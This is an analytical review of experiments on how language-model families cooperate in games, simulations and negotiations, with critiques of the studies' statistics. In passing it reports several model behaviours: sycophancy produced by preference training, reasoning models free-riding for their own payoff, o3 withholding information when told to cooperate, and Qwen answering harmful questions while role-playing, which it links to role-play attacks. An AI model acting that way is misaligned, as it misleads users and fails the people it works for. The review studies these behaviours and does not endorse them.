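Testing whether a tendency is stable across prompts and settings requires giving the same version of each model several tests in several wordings. A model's cooperation rate will almost certainly change, because some tests are more demanding than others, so it is more useful to check whether the models still rank in the same order.

To measure stability across versions, researchers have to give successive models of similar size the same test with the same partners. Otherwise, a difference between a large model and a small one can look like a change over time.

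Showing that a tendency differs between model families requires testing several models from each developer. Suppose one developer's two models cooperate 20 and 60 per cent of the time, and another's cooperate 30 and 70 per cent. The developers' averages differ by only ten points, while models from the same developer differ by 40, so knowing who made a model helps little in predicting how it will behave.

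### Twenty-five models in 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, from April 2026, is the most direct comparison of families. It covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 standard games, with 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are each counted twice, once with extended reasoning and once without. The prompts gave the rules, the number of rounds and the history so far, and labelled the options with neutral letters. The models received no system prompt.

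Sixteen mostly small models played one another, copies of themselves and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move. The plan was five trials for each pairing in each game. Nine frontier models, which cost far more to run, played only the fixed programs, with one trial each.

The models were much alike at coordinating and competing. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth (how many steps of an opponent's reasoning a player anticipates). An index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38.

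For cooperation, the listed rates give a coefficient of about 0.52. The rates range from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over ten games, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis the study cites.

| Developer | Cooperation, small models | Cooperation, frontier models |
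|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39.3–39.8% | 69.0–71.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.5–50.3% | 23.0–53.7% |
| Google | 8.3–56.8% | 35.7–56.2% |
| DeepSeek | 31.0–36.6% | Not tested |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 49.4% | Not tested |
| Mistral | 37.5% | Not tested |
| Meta (Llama) | 19.9% | Not tested |

The study calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but its evidence is a table of averages and ranges that doesn't compare the developer's influence with that of size, reasoning or generation. The developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance across the 25 listed rates, but assigning those rates at random to seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average. The evidence is stronger for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone, where the developer accounts for 36 per cent of the variance, compared with 11 per cent expected by chance, though most of the variation is still between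 models from the same developer.

The clearest difference between families is among frontier models, where all four Claude models cooperated more than the five from OpenAI and Google. Among small models, Claude Haiku ranked in the middle for cooperation.

The study suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku and the larger Claude models had different opponents. After an opponent cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time and Haiku 4.5 did so 68.5 per cent of the time. After a defection, they did so 4.5 and 5.1 per cent of the time. Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72 per cent of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in only 50 per cent. With Opus's share of cooperative opponents, Haiku's rate after the first round would have been about

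0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1 ≈ 51 per cent

instead of 37, which closes nearly half of its gap with Opus. Opus earned some of that cooperation itself, since programs like tit-for-tat reward a cooperative player, so the opponents explain less of the gap than this calculation suggests.

### Cooperation in the final round

Three of the four frontier Claude models still cooperated in more than half of games in the tenth and last round, when cooperating could no longer earn a later reward. The rates were 56.3 per cent for Opus 4.5, 56.9 for Opus 4.6 and 58.9 for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 60.9 per cent in round nine to 32.2 in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 54.1 per cent to zero, and GPT-4.1's from 47.1 to 1.5.

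The study interprets the Claude result as a sign that these models value cooperation for its own sake, though it can't rule out that they didn't reason backward from the end of the game. As in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, the models may also have just been continuing a pattern.

Opus 4.6's cooperation rate of 56.9 per cent in the last round probably understates how readily these models cooperate with a cooperative partner. If it responded to opponents in that round as it did in the others, about 59 per cent of them had just cooperated, and it cooperated with nearly all of those and hardly any of the rest. It would then have been reciprocating through the last round, rather than showing a readiness to help anyone.

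Each Claude figure comes from only 71 to 90 games. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6's rate is roughly 45 to 68 per cent, so the true rate may not be a majority, though its difference from Gemini's zero is more certain.

### Changes between versions

According to the study, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across OpenAI's generations and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across Google's. The OpenAI figures compare GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, so they mix two model sizes. Cooperation also fell within each of these small sizes, from 50.3 to 38.5 and then to 6.3 per cent among the Mini models, and from 15.1 to 1.5 per cent between the two Nano models. OpenAI's larger models show no steady trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent.

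The rise in Google's models likewise holds for Flash but not for Pro, where the rate fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the study's figures, defection slightly less than doubles between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent. This contradicts the study's warning that a firm moving from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often.

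The four frontier Claude models differ by only 2.5 points, but they cover just two adjacent generations. Their conversational style changed more over the same period. In conversations without a task, Opus 4.5 hardly used emoji, while most of Opus 4.6's conversations ended in them.

Some of the similarity within model families also comes from how the study labels models. It calls three Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", a label for models that cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation and less than 3 per cent after defection. GPT-4.1 meets both conditions, at 72.2 and 1.5 per cent, but the study groups it with the Claude models as a "strict reciprocator".

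Anthropic's models share a recognisable vocabulary. In the study's comparison of the words in the models' written reasoning, silhouette scores by developer averaged 0.48 for Anthropic and −0.60 for OpenAI, whose models were closer to other developers' models than to one another.

The debates run by Ko and Geiping seem to contradict this, but they don't show whether the Claude models resemble each other. Gemini Flash was the nearest neighbour of both Claude Haiku and Claude Opus. However, the distance measure includes how widely the neighbour's endpoints are scattered, which favours a model like Gemini Flash, whose endpoints are close together. Opus's endpoints were so scattered that it couldn't have been Haiku's nearest neighbour even if the two had shared a centre.

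### Egoists and altruists among city blocks

Li and colleagues, who simulated 225 agents choosing where to live, sorted six models into two groups. The city has nine blocks with room for 50 agents each, and an agent's utility depends on the share *ρ* of its block that is occupied:

*u*(*ρ*) = 2*ρ* if *ρ* ≤ 0.5, and 1.5 − *ρ* if *ρ* > 0.5.

Agents are best off when every block has 25 of them. But crowding lowers utility less than emptiness does, so an agent in a slightly empty block can gain by moving to a slightly crowded one, which leaves its old neighbours worse off.

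In one example, an o1-mini agent moved to raise its own utility by 0.02, which lowered the city's total by 1.44. A DeepSeek-R1 agent gave up 0.02 to raise the total by 1.40. If *λ* is again the weight an agent gives to what others get, the second move is worthwhile for any *λ* above 0.02 / 1.42, or about 0.014, so an agent needs very little goodwill to choose as DeepSeek-R1 did rather than as o1-mini did.

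Li and colleagues call o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B "Adaptive Egoists", which put themselves first but respond to social norms. They call DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro "Altruistic Optimizers", which put the group first from the start. Li and colleagues then added a message board where agents could post anonymously and like one another's messages. Each cell in the table gives the result without the board, then with it.

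| Model | Altruistic moves | Egoistic moves | Total utility as share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.3%, 2.7% | 14.5%, 12.7% | 85.6%, 93.4% |
| o3-mini | 0.0%, 0.0% | 54.5%, 33.9% | 85.6%, 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0%, 22.7% | 0.0%, 14.5% | 93.5%, 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2%, 6.2% | 6.2%, 5.5% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9%, 53.8% | 22.2%, 0.0% | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8%, 63.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 100%, 100% |

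The three altruistic models reached the best possible arrangement in every condition, and the other three never reached it. This held under three versions of the prompt, so the division is fairly convincing for these six models in this task.

The effect of the board is less clear. In their most popular message, o1-mini agents urged everyone to keep densities balanced by staying put, and the group did better with the board. But o3-mini made no altruistic moves with or without it. When the prompt also told agents to consider how their moves would affect other people's decisions, 26.3 per cent of o3-mini's moves were egoistic without the board and 63.5 per cent with it. Under the same prompt, o1-mini made no egoistic moves without a board and reached 93.6 per cent of the best total, so the change of wording improved its result as much as the board had.

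Qwen is an atypical egoist, since it made no egoistic moves without the board. A third of its moves left both it and the city worse off, which suggests poor calculation more than selfishness.

The percentages also seem to rest on few moves. Gemini's figures of 53.8 per cent altruistic moves and 38.5 per cent that benefited everyone match 7 and 5 moves out of 13. Even if those moves were independent, 7 out of 13 would be compatible with a true rate from about 29 to 77 per cent. The tables give a single figure for each condition and don't show how much runs differed.

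The prompt defined both a "SELF-reward" and a "Collective Reward", and agents in the main version were asked to explain their choices with both in mind. The simulation is therefore much better evidence of how models weigh two stated aims than of whether they would think of the group unprompted.

### The families side by side

The table below gives the results by model family. The free-help column shows the percentage of the ceiling that agents reached when software made the requests. The single-dilemma column comes from the neutral-wording study by Pal and colleagues. The repeated-games column gives rates from the April 2026 study, and the city column gives altruistic moves without the board. A dash means there is no result.

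| Family | Talk without a task | Debate | Free help | Open network | Single dilemma | Repeated games | City blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Warm, reflective | Haiku leads partners | Sonnet 4: 91% | – | Sonnet 4: 0% | 39–72% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 builds templates | GPT-4.1 nano yields most | 15–30% | – | GPT-4o, GPT-5: 0% | 2–54% | 0–0.3% |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro studies itself | Flash Lite spreads flattery | 86–99% | – | 2.5 Pro: 16% | 8–57% | 2.5 Pro: 54% |
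| DeepSeek | – | – | R1: 71% | – | – | 31–37% | 31–52% |
| Llama | – | – | – | – | 3.3 70B: 100% | 3.3 70B: 20% | – |
| Qwen | – | 3.5 spreads flattery | – | – | – | 3.5 Flash: 49% | 2.5 7B: 0% |
| Grok | Invented language | Agrees least | – | – | – | – | – |

The open-network column is empty because most agents on Moltbook don't reveal their model. The first two columns describe manner and influence, so they don't show which model families cooperate more.

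Claude, OpenAI and Gemini models all appear in three of the other columns, and their order differs between columns. Gemini and Claude score almost the same on free help. Gemini is the only one of the three to cooperate at all in the single dilemma, and Claude has the highest average in repeated games. OpenAI's models come last or tie for last each time. By chance, the same family would come last in all three settings one time in nine, so this is only weak evidence of a real difference. The pattern also doesn't hold for every OpenAI model. In repeated games, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini each cooperated more often than 11 of the 17 entries from other developers.

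Tracking individual models is a better test, and four took part in both the free-help experiment and the April 2026 study. In repeated games, their order from most to least cooperative was GPT-4.1 Mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. The rank correlation between that order and their order in the free-help experiment is 0.8 for the share of requests answered, 0.2 for output when software makes the requests, and −0.4 for ordinary output. With four models, even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24.

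Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest case of a model whose cooperation depends on the test. It cooperated in all 50 of Pal and colleagues' single dilemmas, but in only 19.9 per cent of decisions in the April 2026 study, where it ranked 21st of 25. One game in the April study had the same payoffs as Pal and colleagues' dilemmas, but the 19.9 per cent figure covers ten games, and the study used a higher temperature and different wording.

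Some apparent changes are compatible with a constant attitude. Gemini 2.5 Pro shared freely, made altruistic moves in the city and usually defected in the single dilemma. A *λ* between about 0.014 and 0.25 would account for all three, because the agent lost nothing by sharing, very little by moving and at least one point by cooperating in the dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in most of the April 2026 study's decisions but defected in *CoopEval*'s single games, where there were no later rounds and they were told to maximise their own points.

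Models in the same family can differ as much as models from different families. In repeated games, the average rates of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are about 31 points apart, while the rates of individual models span 32 points within Anthropic's family, 49 within Google's and 52 within OpenAI's. In the free-help experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Flash by much more than it led Claude Sonnet 4, though mainly because Flash was poor at asking for information.

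### Why a firm ranking isn't yet possible

Few studies test the same models. The city simulation and the free-help experiment share three: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They rank in the same order in both studies when software makes the requests, but in the ordinary version o3-mini's agents finished slightly more tasks than DeepSeek-R1's. The city simulation includes no Claude model, and its only Qwen model is older and probably much weaker than the one in the April 2026 study. A row in the table can therefore group very different models under one family name.

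Small samples make differences between versions hard to interpret. Frontier models in the April 2026 study completed between 56 and 90 trials of the cooperation games, so they apparently didn't all face the same mix of games and opponents. Gemini 3 Pro's opponents cooperated in 67 per cent of the preceding rounds and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 52 per cent, which makes the two models harder to compare. But the newer model also cooperated less often after an opponent had cooperated (62.8 per cent against 77.5), so the opponents probably don't explain the whole drop in cooperation.

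Reasoning effort is also confounded with model family and version. Turning on extended reasoning hardly changed cooperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8 to 39.3 per cent) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5 to 26.5). But reasoning may still have contributed to OpenAI's steepest fall in cooperation, from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5 Mini, which coincided with a move to models that reason before they answer. The study lists GPT-5 Mini as a non-thinking model without giving the reasoning setting used.

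Models from different developers are hard to compare even with identical prompts, because each developer trains its models to respond to prompts differently. With no system prompt, one model may treat a game as a request for the best move while another treats it as a relationship with a partner. Both responses are real defaults, but adding a single sentence to the prompt might reverse which model is more cooperative.

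## What training and instructions contribute

When two developers' models differ in how much they cooperate, the main possible causes are the human text each model first learned from, its training as a helpful assistant, its training on tasks with checkable answers, and how it responds to the system prompt. To measure the effect of one of these, researchers have to change it and keep the rest fixed. Researchers outside the companies can do that easily only with the prompt.

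### Human text

People have written about colleagues who share files, ignore messages and drive hard bargains, so a base model could continue a conversation in any of these ways. The most likely next line is another answer if two office workers have been answering each other's requests, or a counter-offer if two firms have been haggling over a price.

Base models can already produce the helpful character. Lu and colleagues shifted the internal activity of two of them, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along the assistant direction as the models completed openings such as "My job is to". This led to more completions about supportive professionals, such as therapists, and fewer about a religious purpose.

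In the finished Llama and Qwen models, "generous" was among the traits closest to the assistant character. In Llama and Gemma, "hoarder" and "narcissist" were among the roles furthest from it. But "strategic" was also close to the assistant in Llama. These results show what a model associates with the assistant character, not whether a base model would share a file.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares base models directly with their post-trained counterparts, but on how well they predict play in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. When both received the same plain-text prompts, the base model was the better predictor five times as often as the post-trained one. In the first round, however, the post-trained models won more comparisons, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining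 result is clearly beyond chance.

The base models' advantage therefore seems to depend on the history between players, such as who let whom down. Post-training may shift a model's predictions towards how people ought to play and away from how they respond to disappointment. This doesn't show whether base or post-trained models cooperate more, because a model can predict a selfish move without making one.

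A direct test would let both versions choose, but base models are hard to test fairly. With natural-language or simplified prompts, the base models in this study gave too little probability to valid moves for their predictions to be usable. A more structured prompt solves that problem but may suggest a stance.

### Training as an assistant

Training a model to help users can lead it to help other agents too, but it can also produce indifference if it makes doing nothing seem safer than acting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites experiments on moral decisions in which training on human feedback amplified biases relative to base models. One was omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action, which was 45 percentage points in the models and 5 in people. Moral dilemmas differ greatly from requests for a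 file, though. Training to refuse harmful requests could cause withholding if a model mistakes an ordinary request from another agent for an attempt to extract something.

Sycophancy could come from preference training, in which raters choose the better of two replies and a reward model learns to score replies from those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

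*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))),

where *r* is a reply's score. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, this multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/*β*), where *β* sets the penalty for moving away.

Suppose that 55 per cent of the time, raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user. The difference in scores is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With *β* at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88 per cent of the time, even if no rater wanted flattery.

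When two such models talk, each may treat the other as the user to please. This could explain the growing agreement in Ko and Geiping's debates, but they tested only models that had finished training. To test this explanation, researchers would need to run the same debates with a model before and after preference training, and with a copy trained on ratings from people who had checked the answers. The public intermediate versions of OLMo make the before-and-after comparison possible.

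### Drift from the assistant character

Post-training may also lose some of its influence as a conversation moves away from ordinary tasks. Lu and colleagues measured this drift by pairing each of three open models with each of three models that simulated users. Each pair held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. In all nine pairs, the open model drifted most when it discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI.

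The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how much the model moved from its previous reply. How assistant-like a model is therefore seems to depend mostly on what it has just read. When two models talk, each reads what the other wrote, so two models that discuss their own nature could keep each other away from the assistant character even if neither adds much to the drift.

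A practical request can bring a model back towards its assistant persona after it has drifted away. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker involved in insider trading and answered a series of harmful questions. It moved back towards the assistant persona as the user asked for explanations, and then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. This is consistent with the Grok example, in which a spreadsheet problem briefly gave two copies of the model something useful to discuss.

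When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma far from the assistant persona, both wrote mystical, poetic prose. This resembles Claude's "spiritual bliss" conversations, but they did not steer Claude. A model's distance from the assistant persona also doesn't determine whether it will help or harm. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

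Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit drift, which they call activation capping. If *h* is the model's internal activity, *v* the assistant direction and *τ* the lowest permitted value along it, they replace *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how assistant-like the activity is. The formula raises this value when it falls below *τ* and otherwise changes nothing. This cap cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four tests of ability. A free-help experiment with and without the cap would show whether staying in character makes an agent share more. So far, the evidence links the assistant character more firmly to harmlessness than to cooperation with other agents.

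### Training on tasks with checkable answers

Developers train reasoning models partly on problems whose answers a program can score, such as mathematics and code, and these problems often involve no other party for the model to consider. A model trained this way may also look for the highest-scoring move in a game, which in a single-round public goods game is to contribute nothing. When helping would not lower the model's own score, this habit should lead to indifference at worst, unless the model wrongly thinks it would lose something.

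Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested free-riding in groups of seven copies of a model over 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent and its members shared it equally. Agents could also join an institution that let them spend a token to give another member one token or take away three. The prompt described the rules but gave the agents no goal.

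| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The five reasoning entries each contributed less than any of the four conventional models, and o1-mini often explained its choice as a way to maximise its own payoff. In checks with Llama and o1-mini, the difference remained when the game's parameters changed and when the prompt was written as a story.

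But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differ from the other models in more than their reasoning training. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. That trend is also weak evidence, because the high-effort figure comes from a single run. The o1-preview figure also comes from a single run.

In that high-effort run, agents earned 37 tokens a round, fewer than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. Their contributions should have raised their earnings to about 47.5 (40 + 0.6 × 12.6), so punishments probably destroyed about ten tokens per agent per round. Measuring only contributions would not have revealed this obstruction.

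*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared conventional and reasoning models from four developers. In its public goods game, four players each kept their points or gave them to a pool that was doubled and shared equally. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in single games.

| Conventional model, then reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
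|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied greatly. The DeepSeek pair comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning training, because the company built both models from the same base. But V3, the non-reasoning model, already cooperated little, which left little room for a drop. It did, however, never free-ride in the repeated game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran.

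The Claude comparison uses one model with its thinking switched on or off. It isolates the effect of deliberating before answering, but not the effect of the training that taught the model to deliberate, because the model had that training in both conditions.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o, a conventional model, break its decision into steps. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent with 15 steps. In one example, the last step GPT-4o wrote for itself was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", a goal that wasn't in the original problem. The fall may therefore come less from thinking longer than from the goal GPT-4o added. Giving it the same number of steps, including one to consider how its choice affects the other players, would help to separate the two explanations.

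A model's training can also affect how its partners behave. In ten-round games that mixed the two models, GPT-4o cooperated less than it did among its own copies, and o1 cooperated more. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and ended below 50 per cent. The o1 agents scored higher than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, but groups made up entirely of o1 averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups made up entirely of GPT-4o.

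Later results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Extended thinking hardly changed how much two models cooperated in repeated games, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, shared the most when sharing was free. The early studies give good evidence that some reasoning models free-ride when contributing lowers their score, but much less reason to expect those models to withhold help when helping is free.

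### Written principles and cooperation for its own sake

Anthropic trains Claude partly on written principles. In the published method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and a model also judges which of two replies follows them better. This training could plausibly teach Claude to value cooperation for its own sake.

The best evidence for that comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99 to 100 per cent of first rounds, and they and one other frontier Claude model cooperated in more than half of final rounds. People usually cooperate in only 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds, so imitation of human players doesn't easily explain the result. Fairness and mutual benefit also appeared in the models' written reasoning in the last round. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated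 steadily when using extended thinking, which is consistent with these results.

The written reasoning is less persuasive than it looks. In the study's sample response, from the seventh of ten rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperates after a defection for the strategic reason that mutual cooperation will benefit both players in the long run. The sample is also unusual, since Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection.

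Other results are hard to reconcile with a general value. Claude Sonnet 4 always defected in single dilemmas, and Claude Haiku cooperated much less, though it was presumably trained with similar principles. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed more to the common pool than any other model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, so high cooperation doesn't require Anthropic's method.

Anthropic's models differ from other developers' models in their training text, human ratings, coding tasks and size as well as their principles, so a difference in behavior between developers can't show that the principles are responsible. Testing more Claude models wouldn't solve this, since they would still come from one developer. A proper test would train two copies of one base model identically, except that one copy's principles would leave out concern for others. Researchers could compare the copies in games played once,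 with several wordings, and in free-help tasks without an instruction to cooperate. A model that values others should still cooperate when no later reward is possible and its partner hasn't already cooperated.

### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke off mutual agreement

A model's habits can change between versions without any announced change in its principles. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 escalated into "cosmic comedy" with Kimi K2, but two copies of Sonnet 4.5 stopped themselves. The experimenter told both copies that they were talking with another AI system and could discuss whatever interested them, then started the conversation with a single dot.

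For seven messages, the two copies discussed what it is like to be a language model and pointed out each other's verbal habits. In the eighth, one copy called the exchange "almost too comfortable" and suggested that they write a story about something other than themselves. The other agreed. They took turns adding to a story about two damaged minds, thanked each other and ended by exchanging dots. The experimenter regenerated the eighth message twice, and both times the copies also went on to create something together.

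The interruption wasn't obstructive, because the copy first answered its partner's question about how its last message had come across and then made a proposal the partner could refuse.

The experimenter suggested several possible causes. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 to be less sycophantic, and repeated mutual approval may have looked like sycophancy. But the copies' written reasoning showed no sign of this, and the new direction was still friendly. Training for storytelling might have played a part, although Anthropic hadn't announced any. The experimenter was more intrigued by the idea that a habit from coding might carry over into conversation, since a coding agent has to detect when an approach has stopped working and try another.

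None of these explanations has been tested, and a small experiment complicates all of them. When the experimenter had Kimi K2 write the eighth message instead, it changed course too, though that conversation eventually settled into an exchange of palindromes. The preceding text was apparently enough to prompt a change, even in a model that Anthropic hadn't trained. But two copies of Sonnet 4.5 had written that text, so their training may have steered the conversation towards a change of course.

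Putting Sonnet 4 in the same position, or Sonnet 4.5 into the middle of the "cosmic comedy" conversation, would help show whether the new version matters at that point. Three continuations of one opening can't show how common the habit is, though the habit fits Anthropic's finding that from the 4.5 generation onward, no conversations ended in the bliss pattern.

### The system prompt

A prompt can lead an agent to help by asking it to or by making clear that sharing is allowed. It can also tell the agent to keep to itself, or give it a goal that makes withholding seem useful. The prompt is the easiest cause to isolate because researchers can change one sentence without changing the model.

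In *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Jiang and Akçakır (2025) had models negotiate in assigned roles, each with a fallback outcome if there was no deal. The success rate was 50 to 80 per cent lower without explicit instructions to cooperate than with them. The uninstructed rate was also 50 to 60 per cent below human performance in earlier studies. Giving agents personality traits had inconsistent effects, and even agreeableness made only a marginal difference.

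The instruction has a large effect, but the published abstract does not report the models, prompts or sample sizes, so it is hard to say how widely the effect applies. A failed negotiation may also reflect poor bargaining rather than unwillingness to help. And an agent told to cooperate might accept a deal worse than its fallback, which would still count as a success. Counting only deals that improve on both sides' fallbacks would avoid this.

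GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 single dilemmas but in none of Pal and colleagues' 50. The payoffs and the wording both differed between those studies, so the gap can't measure the effect of wording alone. Pal and colleagues isolated that effect better by changing a single sentence, which in one case ended first-round cooperation in three of their five models.

Models also do not always follow instructions. OpenAI's o3 often withheld information when told to cooperate, though it did better with explicit rules for sharing. Moltbook's instruction to answer replies had little visible effect, perhaps because many accounts never read it.

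A prompt's effect depends partly on post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Suppose that telling a post-trained model to cooperate raises its rate of helping from 50 to 90 per cent, while the same prompt raises the base model's rate only from 40 to 50 per cent. The prompt adds 30 more points after post-training than before it. That difference comes from the combination of the two, but a researcher who tested only the post-trained model would attribute the whole 40-point increase to the prompt.
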